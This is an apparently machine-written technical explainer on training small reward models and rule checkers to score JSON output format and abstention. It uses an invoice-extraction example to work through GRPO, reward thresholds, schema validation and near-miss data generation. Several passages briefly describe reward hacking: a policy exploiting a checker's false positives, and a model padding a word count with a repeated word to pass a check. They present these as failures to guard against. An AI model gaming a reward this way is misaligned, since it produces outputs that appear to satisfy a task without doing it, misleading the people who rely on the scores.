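# Training data for small reward models that score output format and abstention

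## What is being scored, and what can do the scoring?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by giving each output a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring outputs more probable. Among other things, engineers use it to teach two behaviours that matter when software depends on a model. One is writing in a format that other programs can read. The other is abstention, which means declining to answer when the model lacks the necessary knowledge or the information is missing. Abstention differs from a safety refusal, where the model declines a request as harmful, and the two need different training data.

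The score can come from a rule checker, an LLM judge or a small classifier. A rule checker is a program, such as a parser, that applies fixed rules to decide whether an output complies. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess another model's output. A small classifier is a model of roughly 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, trained to return a label or a probability for one narrow property. It is a type of reward model, which is a trained model that turns a prompt and an output into a score. Unlike a parser, a small classifier can respond to meaning, and it takes far less compute to run than a large judge. But it learns its task only from its training examples, including any mistakes in them.

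### An invoice reader

Take a constructed case. A policy reads the text of an invoice and returns four fields as JSON, a plain-text format for exchanging data between programs. The instruction tells it to set `due_date` to `null`, JSON's empty value, if the document does not state a due date. A good output looks like this:

```
{"invoice_id": "INV-2291", "total": 1240.00,
 "currency": "EUR", "due_date": "2026-06-12"}
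```

The task comes with a JSON Schema, a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that a JSON document must have. This one requires all four fields and allows no others. The `invoice_id` must be a string, `total` a number, and `currency` one of EUR, USD and GBP. The `due_date` must be either `null` or a string of four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens.

Two invoices from a supplier in Lyon are identical except for one line. The dated invoice has the line "Due 12/06/2026", which in France means 12 June, and the undated invoice does not.

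### From scores to an update

Several teams working on format and abstention train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the current policy; Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question. The scorer assigns each output a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing an advantage:

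advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy much in one update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. The cycle then repeats with new samples.

Suppose the policy produces four outputs for the dated invoice, and a rule checker gives 1 for satisfying the schema and 0 otherwise. Three comply, and one fails because it writes the total as the string `"1,240.00"`. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each compliant output gets an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433 = 0.58, and the failure gets −0.75 ÷ 0.433 = −1.73. This standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives advantages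 of 0.5 and −1.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards.

GRPO applies an output's advantage to every token in it, so training lowers the probability of the whole failed output, including the correct invoice number. Only the comparison with the other three outputs identifies the total as the problem.

The advantage is relative, so it doesn't depend on the absolute level of the reward. In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts with up to six rule-checked requirements and used the fraction satisfied as the reward. They point out that when every output in a group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the outputs are all perfect or all broken. When rewards differ, rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75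 and 1 produce exactly the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a scorer's slight preference for one output can affect training as much as a strong preference.

### What each scorer takes as input

*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the requirements in a prompt into hard constraints, which a program can check, and soft constraints, such as a professional tone, which require understanding what the text means. The rule checker for the invoice reader takes only the output and the schema, not the invoice, and returns pass or fail.

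The operator of an LLM judge chooses what goes into its prompt, which may include the instruction, the output, the source document and a reference answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge. The model first sorted responses into abstentions and attempts, then compared the attempts with the reference answer.

A small classifier usually takes both the prompt and the output as input. Zeng and colleagues trained three such classifiers, each with 0.6 billion parameters, to give yes-or-no judgments on style, structure and semantic constraints respectively. They used distilled labels, which are produced by a larger model or a rule checker instead of a person. These labels came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger commercial model. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained a reward model on labels from a rule that checked mathematical answers.

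A scorer produces a false positive when it passes an output that lacks the required property, and a false negative when it fails an output that has the property. Precision is the share of passed outputs that have the property, and recall is the share of outputs with the property that pass. For example, 80 of 100 invoice outputs might satisfy the schema. A classifier that passes 72 of those 80, plus 6 of the other 20, has a precision of 72/78, or 92%, and a recall of 72/80, or 90%.

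In the four-output group, a false positive on the quoted total makes all four rewards equal, which leaves no training signal. A false negative on one of the three compliant outputs leaves two passes and two failures, so the update penalizes a correct output exactly as much as the broken one. If false positives follow a pattern, the policy can also learn to produce that pattern, raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

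A scorer's reward precision in training is the share of the outputs it rewards that deserve the reward. Zeng and colleagues measured it at 96.0% for their rule checker, so even a program makes some errors. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, compute abstention precision as the share of a model's abstentions that fell on questions it could not answer. This measures the policy rather than the scorer, so it can be poor even when the scorer makes no errors.

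### Four judgements about one output

"Is this output valid?" can mean four things for the invoice reader: whether the output parses as JSON, whether it satisfies the schema, whether it abstains on the due date, and whether that abstention is warranted, meaning that the invoice gives no due date. The table changes one thing at a time in the good output above.

| Change to the output | Parses | Satisfies the schema | Abstains on the due date | Abstention warranted |
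|---|---|---|---|---|
| closing brace missing | no | no | no | – |
| `total` is `"1,240.00"` | yes | no | no | – |
| `due_date` is `"0000-00-00"` | yes | yes | arguable | only on the undated invoice, if it counts |
| `due_date` is `null` | yes | yes | yes, under this instruction | only on the undated invoice |

A correct program can always determine whether an output parses and whether it complies with a schema, because the first depends only on the output string and the second only on the string and the schema.

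Identifying an abstention takes more than the schema. The schema permits `null` but doesn't define what it means; the instruction does. If the instruction had reserved `null` for invoices already paid, the same output would be an answer rather than an abstention. The string `"0000-00-00"` is also a problem, because it matches the required pattern but isn't a real date. Engineers should reduce these ambiguities by tightening the pattern and choosing one convention for unknown values, though that convention would still be defined outside the schema.

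A scorer that receives only the output and the schema cannot determine whether an abstention was warranted. The policy can return identical objects, with `null` as the due date, for the dated and the undated invoice, though `null` is correct only for the undated one. The scorer must give both objects the same verdict, so it is wrong on one of them. More training examples do not help, because the scorer needs the invoice as an input.

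When a policy answers from memory, there is no document to consult, so what counts as "warranted" depends on what the policy knows. An and Xu count a question as unknown if the model answered it incorrectly before their training began. A scorer using that definition needs a record of the model's earlier attempts. In other cases, the scorer lacks even a record like this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and receives an answer about cellphones. The error can't be detected from the prompt or the response.

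It makes sense, then, to score format and content separately. An and Xu had their model wrap an answer and a statement of confidence in tags. They awarded 0.125 for each of four correct tags and 0.5 for the right order, and counted the rewards for accuracy and confidence only if the format score was perfect. The same rule suits invoices, since a program that cannot parse the output cannot use a correct due date inside it.

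### What an abstention should earn

Behind the gate, the reward needs a value for a right answer, a value for a wrong one, and a value for abstaining. Those three numbers imply how sure the policy should be before it answers. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right. Answering earns *p* × right + (1 − *p*) × wrong on average, and abstaining earns a fixed amount. Answering pays when

*p* > (abstain − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong)

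*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which gives a threshold of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same threshold, (0.5 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.5, because they are the first three values halved, plus a half. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so it computes identical advantages from either scheme. The advantages differ only if the engineer adds another reward, say for format, because a right answer then beats a wrong one by 2 points in the first scheme and by 1 in the second.

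Suppose one output for the dated invoice gives 12 June, one gives `null`, and two read the date in American order and give 6 December. With rewards of 1 for a correct date, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong date, the advantages are 1.51 for the correct date, 0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each wrong date. The abstention becomes more probable even though the date was on the page, because the other outputs scored worse on average.

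If abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer, the threshold falls to zero and guessing is always worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and find that most popular benchmarks grade this way. Wei and colleagues compared a right-or-wrong reward with the three-valued reward by training a Llama model of eight billion parameters with retrieved documents in the prompt. On average across four benchmarks, the right-or-wrong reward led to 52.2% right answers and 47.7% wrong ones, with almost no abstentions. The three-valued reward led to 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. It lowered accuracy by about 8 points and errors by about 29, which is better overall wherever a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

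Under GRPO, it makes no difference that `null` earns only 0 on the undated invoice, where it is the correct value. No date can be right, so each group contains only abstentions and wrong answers. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *KARL* that abstention has a positive advantage in such groups for any reward above the wrong-answer value. With only two reward values present, the size of the gap between them cancels when GRPO normalizes rewards within the group.

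A confidence threshold of 0.5 is low for paying invoices. To set a threshold *t*, Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and 0.75 needs 3 (their paper mistakenly prints 2). In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tests a later version of the rule that gives *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which leads to the same threshold.

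All of this describes an ideal maximiser of reward, and actual models can behave differently. Moon stated the rule in the prompt to twelve open-model checkpoints. In a format that offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

Training on the rule can also lose the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and also shows policies collapsing into constant abstention. In a group with three abstentions and one wrong date, the wrong date has an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right date in its place would have an advantage of +1.73. When answers are that rare in a group, the pushes for and against answering balance at *p* = 0.5, whatever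 the penalty.

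## What can a rule checker decide, and how often is it wrong?

A rule checker for the invoice reader can find the JSON in the policy's reply, parse it, validate the result against the schema, and compare each value with a reference answer. The first three steps need only the reply and the schema. The comparison also needs the reference answer, so a person or another model must already have read the invoice correctly.

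### Finding and parsing the JSON

Suppose the policy returns the good output from earlier, with every value correct, but wraps it in a Markdown code fence, with three backticks and the word "json" above the object and three backticks below it. A checker that parses the whole reply rejects it at the first character, because a JSON document can't begin with a backtick, while a checker that strips fences first accepts it.

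Whether a checker should accept a code fence around JSON depends on the instruction. The fence violates an instruction to return the object and nothing else, but most people would accept it if the instruction only said to return JSON. The safest approach is to use the same code to extract the JSON in training and in production, so that the reward matches what the receiving program can use.

How strictly a checker reads a reply can change scores a lot. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on writing tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, with 59 types of requirement that a program can check. Its strict score applies the checks to the reply as written, while its loose score also tries the reply without its first line, without its last line, and without Markdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 satisfied every requirement on 73.5% of prompts under the strict score and 84.0% under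 the loose one, while GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% under both. Haiku tended to open with a heading, and on 13 prompts this meant the reply didn't start with the required word. So a comparison between two policies can depend on how the checker treats a heading.

Lenient extraction also causes errors. A common shortcut takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. If the policy writes a draft object and then a corrected one, the extracted string contains both and doesn't parse. Taking the first complete object instead means scoring the draft. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, avoided the problem by having their policy put its answer between two tags. A reply without the tags gets no reward for its content, even if its JSON is good. A separate reward is 1 if the tags are arranged correctly and 0 otherwise.

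Parsing is the most dependable step, though parsers differ in some details. If an object contains `total` twice with different values, many parsers keep the last value and report no error. Python's standard parser also accepts `NaN`, which isn't valid JSON. A checker can therefore pass an output that the accounting software rejects or reads differently.

### Validating against the schema

Some schema validators have bugs. The maintainers of JSON Schema publish an official test suite that focuses on difficult cases. *Blaze* (Viotti, 2025) reports that version 6.12.6 of ajv, a very popular JavaScript validator, fails more than 200 of these tests, and that version 4.23.0 of Python's `jsonschema` package also gives some wrong results. Viotti's company publishes Blaze, a competing validator, but anyone can check these results by running the test suite. The number of failed tests doesn't measure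 the error rate on invoices, because a schema with four plain fields uses few of the features that the suite covers.

Regular expressions are more likely to matter here. Under the standard, validators should interpret them by JavaScript's rules, but Viotti found that some use their own language's engine instead, and that this broke some real schemas even for validators that had passed the official tests. For example, `$` matches the end of the string in JavaScript, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. If the pattern for `due_date` ends in `$`, a date followed by a line break passes in Python and fails in JavaScript.

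To exclude `"0000-00-00"`, an engineer could add `"format": "date"` to the schema, but many validators ignore the `format` keyword unless the user enables format checks. Without those checks, the schema would accept the same dates as before. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) enabled them in *JSONSchemaBench* when they tested how well various tools produce schema-compliant output.

### Comparing the values

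A JSON invoice can match its schema and still be wrong in every field. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both validity and accuracy in models that read images into JSON. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced schema-valid output 97.7% of the time but got 73.1% of the fields right. Only 18.9% of its outputs were entirely correct, even with some tolerance for near matches. A reward for validity alone would have given nearly all of its outputs full marks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

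Feng and colleagues also trained a model of three billion parameters with a reward that combines the checks:

- If the output is not valid JSON, the reward is −0.1.
- Otherwise, the reward is *a* × (field match)², where *a* is 1.0 if the output satisfies the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't.

Field match is the share of reference fields that the output reproduces. Squaring it makes the last correct field worth the most. With four fields, the first correct one adds 0.06 to the reward of a schema-valid output, and the fourth adds 0.44.

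Agarwal and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to convert unstructured text into JSON, with manufacturing records in mind. Their content reward is

reward = (key match + length ratio) ÷ 2

Key match is the number of keys with the same value in both objects, divided by the number of distinct keys across the two. The length ratio is the shorter object's length divided by the longer's. The result is rounded to one decimal place, and output that doesn't parse earns 0. Their pseudocode includes no schema validation.

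The table shows the results of both formulas on outputs for the dated invoice, using exact matching. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether length means the number of keys or the number of characters. In the table, it means the number of keys.

| Output for the dated invoice | Feng and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| all four fields right | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| all four right, plus a forbidden `supplier` field | 0.80 | 0.8 |
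| `due_date` is `"2026-12-06"` | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| `due_date` is `null` | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| `total` is `"1,240.00"` | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| schema-valid, but every value wrong | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| closing brace missing | −0.10 | 0.0 |

The first formula mainly rewards correct values and reduces the score by only 20% for a schema violation, so an object with a forbidden extra field scores higher than a valid object with the wrong date. This is sensible if someone will repair the output. If the receiving program rejects anything that breaks the schema, the engineer should use a format gate like An and Xu's instead.

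Field match also ignores any fields the policy adds. In the invoice reader, the schema forbids extra fields, so adding them lowers the score by 20%. Under a schema that allowed them, the policy could invent twenty fields and still score 1.00. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their metric. Key match penalizes invented fields because they increase its denominator.

The second formula gives half its reward for having the right number of keys, so an object that does scores 0.5 even if none of its values are correct. A wrong date lowers the score by only 0.1 after rounding. Writing the total as a string lowers it by no more than that, although it breaks the schema.

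Neither formula gives credit for abstaining when the policy is unsure. On the dated invoice, `null` scores the same as a wrong date, so guessing can only raise the score. If the second formula counts length in characters, `null` scores 0.8 and a wrong date scores 0.9, because `null` is shorter. On the undated invoice, `null` gets full marks if the reference value is `null`. To teach caution, an engineer would need to score `due_date` separately, with different values for a wrong date and an unnecessary `null`.

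The comparison is also only as accurate as the reference answer. Human experts checked the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built, but nobody checked the answers in their 114,000 training examples, which large commercial models had written. During training, the deterministic program was therefore rewarding agreement with another model. If that model had misread a date, the program would have penalized the correct date every time.

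Even a correct reference may be one of several acceptable answers. When Feng and colleagues examined why so few outputs were entirely correct, they often found fields that had the right meaning but different wording from the reference, even though they already allowed approximate matches on some fields, using edit distance for strings and relative error for numbers. Approximate matching would work poorly for due dates. `"2026-06-13"` shares nine of its ten characters with the right date, so any similarity threshold below 0.9 would accept it. Exact matching would reject `"INV 2291"` when the reference is `"INV-2291"`, though a bookkeeper would probably accept it. It's better to choose a comparison for each field. Dates and amounts should match exactly after parsing, and invoice numbers should match after the program removes spaces and punctuation.

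### Preventing invalid output instead of scoring it

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid document and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, after the invoice reader has written `"currency": "`, it can continue only with EUR, USD or GBP.

If this works perfectly, there is no need for a format reward, since every completed output in a GRPO group would earn the same one. The reward would have to deal with what the schema leaves open:

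- **Truth.** Suppose the policy is about to write the total as `1,240.00`, without quotation marks. The decoder allows the `1`, and it allows the comma, because a comma can end a number in JSON. It then blocks the `2`, because a new field has to begin. The output is a valid object with a total of 1.
- **Completeness.** The decoder can insist on all four fields. If the schema also had a list of line items, the decoder couldn't tell that the policy had stopped after nine of twelve.
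- **Justified nulls.** The decoder permits both `null` and a date on every invoice. If the schema did not allow `null`, the decoder would force the policy to invent a due date for the undated invoice.

In practice, constrained decoding doesn't work perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues say it guarantees full adherence to a schema, which is true of an ideal decoder. Geng and colleagues tested the early-2025 versions of six systems on about 10,000 real schemas. They generated one output per schema and counted how often the system accepted the schema and produced a valid object. The open-source systems all ran the same small Llama model, but OpenAI's system used OpenAI's own model, so its results aren't directly comparable.

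| System | Function calls | GitHub schemas, 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without constraints | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

OpenAI's system refused most of the large schemas, but its outputs were valid for all those it accepted. Outlines often ran out of time. Refusals and timeouts are easy to notice. It is more dangerous for a decoder to accept a schema and then permit output that violates it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar permitted invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in only one, although Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories. This is a good reason to keep validating the output even when the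 decoder is supposed to guarantee that it follows the schema.

More recent results are consistent with this. Feng and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Google models on about 1,200 examples whose schemas both companies' structured-output services support. With the services on, between 94.5% and 99.8% of outputs were valid. Four of the six models produced valid output more often when given the schema in a prompt instead.

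It is less clear whether constraints make the content worse. All six models in that comparison got fewer fields right with the structured-output service than with a prompt, a drop of 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Geng and colleagues found the reverse on three reasoning tasks, where the best decoder raised a Llama model's accuracy by about three to four points. Their schema had only two fields, and the first let the model reason before answering. The six-model comparison tested extraction from images into nested schemas, using commercial services whose workings are not public. Invoice extraction looks more like the image task, so an engineer should measure field accuracy with and without the decoder before relying on it.

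### What an audit of checkers found

Bonás and colleagues tested a rule checker by comparing 100 of its verdicts with a human annotator's judgement. The verdicts, 53 passes and 47 fails, were on outputs from six models. The annotator judged whether each output satisfied the requirement in question, without seeing the program's verdict. The annotator agreed with the program in 92 cases, including all 53 passes. In the other eight, the program had failed an output that the annotator considered compliant.

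The checker's reported precision of 100% comes from only 53 passes. If 5% of its passes were wrong, a sample of that size would still show no errors about 7% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with the 96.0% reward precision that Zeng and colleagues measured for their own rule checker.

The 92% agreement overstates the benchmark's error rate, because the audit deliberately included almost as many fails as passes, while most verdicts in the benchmark are passes. Eight of the 47 fails were wrong, or 17%. If one verdict in ten is a fail, about 1.7% of all verdicts are wrong, which is consistent with the paper's estimate that fixing the checks would raise most models' scores by one to two points. The 17% is more worrying for training a policy, because about one in six of the outputs the checker penalized had done what was asked.

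Bonás and colleagues chose the requirements behind these figures because a program can check them, so they left out instructions such as "use formal register". A checker that tried to cover such instructions would presumably be wrong more often.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors are bugs, where the code doesn't do what the programmer intended. Two of the eight wrong verdicts in the audit came from a check for first-person pronouns. In Portuguese, "nos" can be a pronoun or a contraction meaning "in the", and the code mistook the contraction for the pronoun. The Python pattern in the invoice reader that accepts a date followed by a line break is the same kind of error. These bugs are easy to fix once someone notices them, and a few dozen hand-written test cases will catch many of them.

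In other cases the code works as intended, but its specification is stricter than the instruction. This accounts for five of the eight wrong verdicts. The prompt asked for a bulleted list, and the checker required a minimum number of items that the prompt never mentioned. The eighth error was similar. The output used a valid connecting word that wasn't on the checker's fixed list. The invoice in a Markdown fence is another example if the instruction didn't forbid fences.

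A specification that is too narrow can train a policy to give false answers. Suppose the instruction is to report an invoice's currency and the invoice is in Swiss francs, but the schema permits only EUR, USD and GBP. The checker fails the correct answer, `"CHF"`, and passes `"EUR"`, so the policy is rewarded for misreporting the currency. Constrained decoding with the same schema would make the correct answer impossible. Rewarding false answers does more damage than rejecting a code fence, which only teaches the policy to leave out some backticks. When engineers find that a checker is too strict, they should look at which outputs it accepts in place of the ones it wrongly rejects.

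Mismatches of this kind are hard to find by testing the code, because the code does what its author meant it to do. Someone has to compare it with the prompt. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, automated this comparison when they rewrote the prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. Changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", for instance, also requires changing the checker's settings and defining in code how close counts as "around". They gave a language model each new prompt and the code that would check the responses, and asked it to flag any problems. It flagged 898 of 900 cases in which they had planted errors. They designed the check to catch as many flaws as possible, even if it also rejected some sound cases. That suits a one-off review of a few hundred prompts, where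 a false alarm only means that someone has to look again.

The remaining errors come from properties that no practical rule can check. Bonás and colleagues point out that a model asked for an 80-word summary could write the Portuguese word for "summary" 80 times and pass. The word count would be correct, so their audit would not have counted this as an error. To guard against such replies, they added an LLM judge whose coherence score makes up a third of the final score.

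For the invoice reader, the checker must decide whether `null` was warranted. A rule that searches the invoice for the word "Due" followed by a date would get both invoices from Lyon right, but it would miss "Payable by 12 June". Adding "payable" to the rule would fix that but still miss "30 days net", where the reader has to find the invoice date and add 30 days. The expanded rule might also mistake 3 May for the due date in "Payable by the date in your contract dated 3 May", which doesn't give one. Any new supplier can use another phrase, and the engineer usually learns of it only after the checker has scored it wrongly.

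An answer key avoids this, because the checker only has to compare two values. But to create the key, a person or a model must first read every training invoice, including the unusual ones. Without a key, the scorer has to read the invoice, which requires an LLM judge or a trained classifier.

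## How are near-miss examples made from valid structured outputs?

A small classifier learns to recognize bad outputs from the examples in its training set. If the bad examples were all poems and error messages, it could reject them without learning anything about invoices, and it might then accept an invoice whose total is wrongly in quotation marks. It needs hard negatives, which are non-compliant outputs that closely resemble compliant ones. A near-miss is a hard negative that breaks exactly one requirement, so the classifier can't rely on any other fault to reject it.

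Format is the easiest property to build near-miss examples for, because a validator can label them. Collecting real failures is slow if the policy is good. The best model in the image-to-JSON test by Feng and colleagues broke its schema in 2.3% of outputs, so an engineer would need about 43 outputs to get one failure. Deliberately breaking valid outputs is quicker. Software testers already do this to find bugs in parsers. *Large Language Models Based JSON Parser Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (Zhong, Cao and Zhang, 2024) describes mutation-based fuzzing, in which a program makes small changes to valid inputs and feeds them to the software under test.

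No published study appears to have trained a reward model on valid outputs mutated to violate a JSON Schema. The procedure below combines fuzzing with methods from research on instruction following, software agents and mathematics, so some of its parts have been tested but not the full procedure.

### Mutating the output

1. Take an output and confirm with the validator that it satisfies the schema. This is the seed.
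2. Pick one mutation operator, a small program that makes one kind of change, and apply it once.
3. Run the extraction code, the parser and the validator on the result.
4. Store the result with the validator's verdict as its label, whatever the operator was supposed to do.
5. Record the seed, the operator and the validator's full list of errors.
6. Discard the example if the set already contains the same output with the same schema.

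The invoice reader's schema looks like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "invoice_id": {"type": "string"},
   "total":      {"type": "number"},
   "currency":   {"enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"]},
   "due_date":   {"type": ["string", "null"],
                  "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"}},
 "required": ["invoice_id", "total", "currency", "due_date"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
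```

The last line forbids any field that the schema doesn't list. The pattern applies only to strings, so `null` passes. The table shows the results of applying eleven operators to the good output for the dated invoice.

| Operator | Result | Verdict | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete a required key | no `currency` | fail | one missing key |
| misspell a key | `duedate` instead of `due_date` | fail | one missing key and one forbidden key |
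| turn a number into a string | `"total": "1240.00"` | fail | wrong type |
| leave the enumeration | `"currency": "CHF"` | fail | value not in the list |
| change the date layout | `"due_date": "12/06/2026"` | fail | pattern doesn't match |
| add a key | `"supplier": "Moreau"` | fail | one forbidden key |
| nest a value | `"total": {"value": 1240.00}` | fail | wrong type |
| nest the whole object | `{"invoice": {...}}` | fail | four missing keys and one forbidden key |
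| truncate | closing brace missing | fail | doesn't parse |
| add prose | "Here is the invoice:" before the object | depends on the extraction code | doesn't parse, or nothing |
| swap a permitted value | `"currency": "USD"` | pass | nothing |

A single mutation can break more than one requirement, so it doesn't always produce a near-miss. A misspelt key breaks two requirements, and wrapping the object in another object breaks five. An engineer who wants strict near-misses can keep only the examples with a single recorded error, though some validators stop at the first error unless the user asks for all of them. Misspelt keys are still worth keeping because a policy can easily produce them.

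The output with USD has the right format, but its currency is wrong because the invoice is in euros. Its label in the format classifier's training data should be "pass". Invented values like this one are useful for training a different classifier that takes the invoice as input.

Duplicates are surprisingly common. The correct outputs for the two invoices from Lyon differ only in the due date, so deleting `due_date` from each produces the same string. If one copy went into the training set and the other into the test set, the test would partly measure memorization. The comparison in step 6 must include the schema, because the same output can pass one schema and fail another.

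### Why the validator has to supply the label

A mutated output can still be valid, even though the operator was written to break something. Labeling every mutated output "fail" without running the validator would mislabel only one or two rows of the table, because the invoice schema is strict, but such errors are much more common with a looser schema. In the validation specification from JSON Schema (2022), keywords impose requirements on a document, so a document may do anything that no keyword forbids.

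Viotti gives an example schema with a first name, a middle name, a last name and an age, of which only the first and last names are required. The schema doesn't contain `additionalProperties`. Three of the operators above can fail to break it:

- Deleting `age` leaves a valid document, because the key is optional.
- Adding `nickname` leaves a valid document, because extra keys are allowed unless `additionalProperties` restricts them.
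- Misspelling `age` as `aeg` also leaves a valid document, because it amounts to deleting an optional key and adding an extra one. It even switches off the check on the value. The schema requires `age` to be a whole number of at least zero, but it accepts `"aeg": -5`.

A classifier trained to treat these outputs as failures would penalize a policy for output that the validator accepts. Most people would still call the key `aeg` a mistake, which can be fixed by setting `additionalProperties` to `false` and rerunning the validator. Overriding the label by hand would make the training data inconsistent with the production check.

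An edit meant to violate a type requirement can also leave the output valid. For example, if an operator changes the quantity `3` to `3.0` where an integer is required, the output still passes because the current version of JSON Schema counts any number without a fractional part as an integer.

For dates, the label can depend on whether the user has turned on format checks. A specification on the site of the IETF, an internet standards body, makes these checks optional. According to the release notes for JSON Schema (2019), the checks were on by default in the previous version and have been off by default since. If the invoice schema used `"format": "date"` instead of a pattern, two engineers could run the same validator with different settings and get opposite labels for `"12/06/2026"`.

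The engineer should store the validator's version, its settings, and the schema language's version with the data. The language is still changing, and the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) is a new draft.

Parsers disagree about duplicate keys and `NaN`, and Zhong and colleagues also list null fields, trailing commas and the precision of numbers. Their project runs the same input through several parsers and examines the cases where the results differ. The same method works for training data. If the production parser accepts an output that a strict parser rejects, the engineer can either review the example and decide whether to tolerate it, or leave it out.

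### Keeping the output and changing the requirement

An engineer can also make a valid output fail by changing the schema instead of the output. The good output for the dated invoice stops complying if the engineer removes EUR from the permitted currencies, makes a `supplier` field required, or changes the type of `total` to string. The validator has to run again here as well, because many schema changes leave a given output valid, such as removing GBP when the invoice is in euros.

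Combining both kinds of change prevents a shortcut. Take two versions of the output and two versions of the schema:

| Output | Schema requires a number | Schema requires a string |
|---|---|---|
| `"total": 1240.00` | pass | fail |
| `"total": "1240.00"` | fail | pass |

Each output appears once with each label, and so does each schema. A classifier that reads only the output or only the schema can label at most two of the four pairs correctly, so it has to compare output and schema to get all four right. If the training data had mutated outputs but only one schema, the classifier could learn that quoted totals are always wrong and then reject correct output for a customer whose accounting software requires strings.

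If the classifier will only handle one fixed schema, this shortcut is harmless and the input doesn't need to include the schema. The crossed design is well worth the extra examples if the classifier must handle many schemas.

Random changes to a schema can produce one that no developer would write, such as a schema that permits only GBP on invoices from Lyon. Real revisions are better. If a company renamed `dueDate` to `due_date`, every output logged before the change is a real model output that fails under the new schema.

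### Dropping a constraint from the prompt

Many requirements exist only as a sentence in the prompt, so there is no schema to change. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to get labelled examples for these requirements, and the same group tested it further in *Instructions are all you need* (2025). The group started from 3,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to add up to five constraints to each. A model then answered each prompt with the first constraint, then with the first two, and so on.

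Call the *k*-th constraint *c*ₖ, and the response to the prompt with the first *k* constraints *o*ₖ. Each constraint gives two training examples:

- *o*ₖ with *c*ₖ gets the label 1, because the model wrote it with the constraint in the prompt.
- *o*ₖ₋₁ with *c*ₖ gets the label 0, because the model wrote it before the constraint was there.

In one of their examples, a story has Kathy spreading rumours about Sue, and a constraint asks for a time limit on the events. The responses labelled 0 and 1 both describe the quarrel, but the one labelled 1 also starts the rumours on Monday and ends the friendship by the end of the week.

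The labels are pseudo-labels because they come from how the data was made, without anyone judging the responses. The method doesn't edit any text, and most responses appear with both a positive and a negative label. For example, the response written with two constraints is a positive for the second constraint and a negative for the third, so the classifier has to use both the constraint and the response.

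The classifier *f* returns the probability that a response satisfies a constraint. Training minimizes binary cross-entropy, which for each pair is

loss = −log *f*(*o*ₖ, *c*ₖ) − log(1 − *f*(*o*ₖ₋₁, *c*ₖ))

If the classifier scores the later response 0.9 and the earlier one 0.2, the loss with natural logarithms is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If it scores both 0.9, the loss is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41, nearly all of it from the earlier response.

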